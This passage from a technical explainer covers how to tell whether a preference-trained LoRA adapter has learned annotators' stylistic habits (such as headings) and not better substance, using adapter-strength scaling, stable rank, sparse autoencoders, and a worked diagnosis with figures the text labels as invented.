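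The method separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If both answers in every pair have the same layout, the labels can't reveal a preference for headings, however strong. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* describes the same approach and reports that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. One of these concepts was an answer of several paragraphs with headers. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, instead compress a dataset's preferences into a short list of written principles, which may also reveal annotators' biases.

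Developers can find one annotator's style by estimating each feature's effect separately for each person. If headings strongly affect the choices of three annotators and hardly affect those of the other thirty, a model trained mostly on the three annotators' choices is at risk of copying their style. If headings affect everyone's choices equally, the audit can't show whether they make answers easier to read or the whole group shares a habit. Developers may also attribute choices to a feature when the cause is something that accompanies it. For instance, if a stronger model wrote most of the answers with headings, annotators may have chosen those answers because they were correct.

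An audit describes what an adapter could learn from the labels. Whether it does depends on the training.

### Turning the adapter up and down

Before merging a LoRA adapter into the model, a developer can change its strength without further training:

$$W' = W + c\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives the original model, and setting $c = 1$ gives the trained one. The developer has the model answer the same prompts at several values of $c$ and measures style and quality separately at each.

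If the number of correct answers rises until $c = 0.5$ and then levels off, while the number of headings keeps growing until $c = 1$, the second half of the correction adds formatting without any measured gain in accuracy. The developer could then run the adapter at half strength. If the number of correct answers and the number of headings both rise until $c = 1$, this test can't separate the two effects.

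To compare ranks, the developer can vary $c$ and plot quality against style, with one curve for each adapter. If the rank-128 adapter shows more of the annotators' habits than the rank-8 adapter at the same quality, it has probably learned more style relative to substance. Comparing at equal quality, like comparing at equal KL divergence, avoids penalising the larger adapter only because it has moved further from the starting model.

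The results need careful interpretation because a language model's behavior doesn't change in proportion to its weights. An adapter at half strength isn't equivalent to one halfway through training, and values of $c$ above 1 can damage the text for reasons unrelated to style. Percentages can also mislead, by making a habit seem to appear early when its log-odds grow steadily. For example, if a habit's log-odds grow in proportion to $c$ and it rises from 50% of answers to 99% at full strength, it already appears in 91% at half strength. Reporting log-odds or average counts avoids this problem.

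### Why numbers from the weights are not enough

It would be much cheaper to detect copied style from the adapter's weights alone. One candidate is stable rank, which compares an update's total squared strength with that of its strongest direction:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}$$

The $s_i$ are the singular values, with $s_1$ the largest. In the earlier example, where one of two directions has 90% of the squared strength, the stable rank is 1.1 and the effective rank is about 1.4.

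In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping measured the stable rank of LoRA updates in two sizes of RoBERTa on three language-understanding tasks. They varied the nominal rank from 1 to the full width of the layer and chose the best learning rate for each setting. The stable rank of the update grew much more slowly than its nominal rank. Accuracy stayed high while the stable rank of the adapted weights, $W + \Delta W$, remained close to that of the original weights. Beyond a certain point, accuracy fell, and further training moved the weights further from the original ones.

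That point differed between tasks and models, so a developer can't use a fixed threshold as an alarm. The measure may also mainly reflect the size of the update, because a small correction barely changes the stable rank of a large matrix. In that case, a simpler measure of how far the weights have moved might work just as well. Awofeso and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to optimisation following less useful directions, but they didn't measure style.

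Any number that depends only on an update's singular values has a more basic problem. Rotating all of the update's output directions together can completely change what the update does, but leaves every singular value unchanged. An update that adds headings could therefore have the same singular values as one that corrects facts. Stable rank also stays the same if the whole update becomes ten times as strong. Effective rank has both problems, and it didn't separate working adapters from collapsed ones in Kazakov and Javat's experiments.

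Sparse autoencoders are more informative than singular values because they assign meanings to directions. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* compares ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 by subtracting the original model's activations from the adapted model's, then training autoencoders on the difference. At a late layer of Gemma-2-9B, the number of active features per token rose from 30 at rank 4 to 42 at rank 32. At a middle layer, it was 14 at rank 4, 11 at rank 8, and about 17 at ranks 16 and 32.

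This count isn't a reliable sign of copied style either. On the paper's test prompts, the adapters produced the same text as the original model, so the extra features had no visible effect on style. The study also used only one random seed and no preference pairs.

The paper's geometric measures hardly changed with rank, which it takes as a sign that adapters of every size use directions that are largely new to the model. It matched each adapter feature to the most similar of 16,384 features in the original model, and the average similarity was 0.071, where 1 means the same direction. The paper compares this with an expected value of about zero for random directions, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in a space this large would average about 0.067. Similarly, the angles between the two sets of features averaged 74°, and random sets of the same size would average about 77°.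 The adapter's features may be new, or the autoencoders may have learned many directions that mean very little. Comparing two autoencoders trained separately on the original model would help distinguish these explanations, and the paper names this comparison as a priority.

In the study, public autoencoders made for the original model reconstructed the adapter's changes less accurately than predicting no change would have. They were built for complete activations, so using them on differences isn't a fair test of their normal use. Still, finding no style features with such a tool doesn't show that the adapter has learned none.

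### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer uses DPO to train a rank-8 and a rank-128 adapter on the same preference pairs, and tests each on 2,000 new pairs from annotators who labeled the training data and 2,000 from annotators who didn't. Outside readers then make 1,000 blind comparisons between the two adapters' answers, not counting ties.

Style distance is the average gap, in standard deviations, between an adapter's answers and the answers the training annotators chose, across features such as length, headings and polite phrases. ROUGE-L uses the same chosen answers as references. The first row shows the results for rank 8, and each of the other rows shows a possible result for rank 128.

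| Adapter | Training pairs | Familiar annotators | Unseen annotators | Style distance | ROUGE-L | Human wins against rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | 74% | 70% | 66% | 0.60 | 0.31 | – |
| Rank 128, copied style | 80% | 75% | 65% | 0.25 | 0.37 | 43% |
| Rank 128, better substance | 80% | 75% | 71% | 0.58 | 0.35 | 58% |
| Rank 128, memorising | 98% | 68% | 64% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 46% |
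| Rank 128, style that readers like | 80% | 75% | 71% | 0.25 | 0.37 | 58% |
| Rank 128, broken text | 80% | 75% | 71% | 1.90 | 0.06 | 4% |

In the copied-style row, accuracy rises by 5 points for familiar annotators and falls by 1 for unseen ones. The answers also move much closer to the annotators' style, and outside readers like them less. With 1,000 comparisons, a 43% win rate is more than four standard errors below 50%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should still rule out oversized steps by retraining the rank-128 adapter at a lower learning rate. If the pattern remains, the developer can use edited pairs to identify which habits the adapter relies on, and ties or labels from more annotators may reduce them.

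If the answers improved in substance, accuracy would rise by the same amount for both groups and the style distance would barely change. Readers prefer these answers, so the extra capacity seems to have been useful. Checking the facts in a sample would strengthen this conclusion, because the style distance covers only the features the developer chose to count.

The memorising adapter gets 98% of its training pairs right but does slightly worse than the rank-8 adapter on new pairs from both groups. A lower rank or an earlier stopping point should help. Neither would obviously fix the copied-style adapter, whose accuracy on new pairs from familiar annotators is still improving.

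The adapter whose style readers like has the same style distance and ROUGE-L as the adapter that copied its annotators' style. Only the judgments of unseen annotators and outside readers distinguish the two. Under the earlier definition, the style readers like isn't a fault, provided those readers could tell whether the answers were right.

In the last row, the adapter still ranks answers written by others as well as before, but it can no longer write readable ones, much like the models that repeated "textt". Reading a few of its answers would reveal this.

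Real results may combine several of these patterns. A larger adapter might get more facts right and also add unnecessary headings, leaving the overall human win rate close to 50%. Separate scores for substance and form would show whether one had improved while the other had worsened. If so, running the adapter at lower strength might keep some of the gain in accuracy while removing some of the headings.
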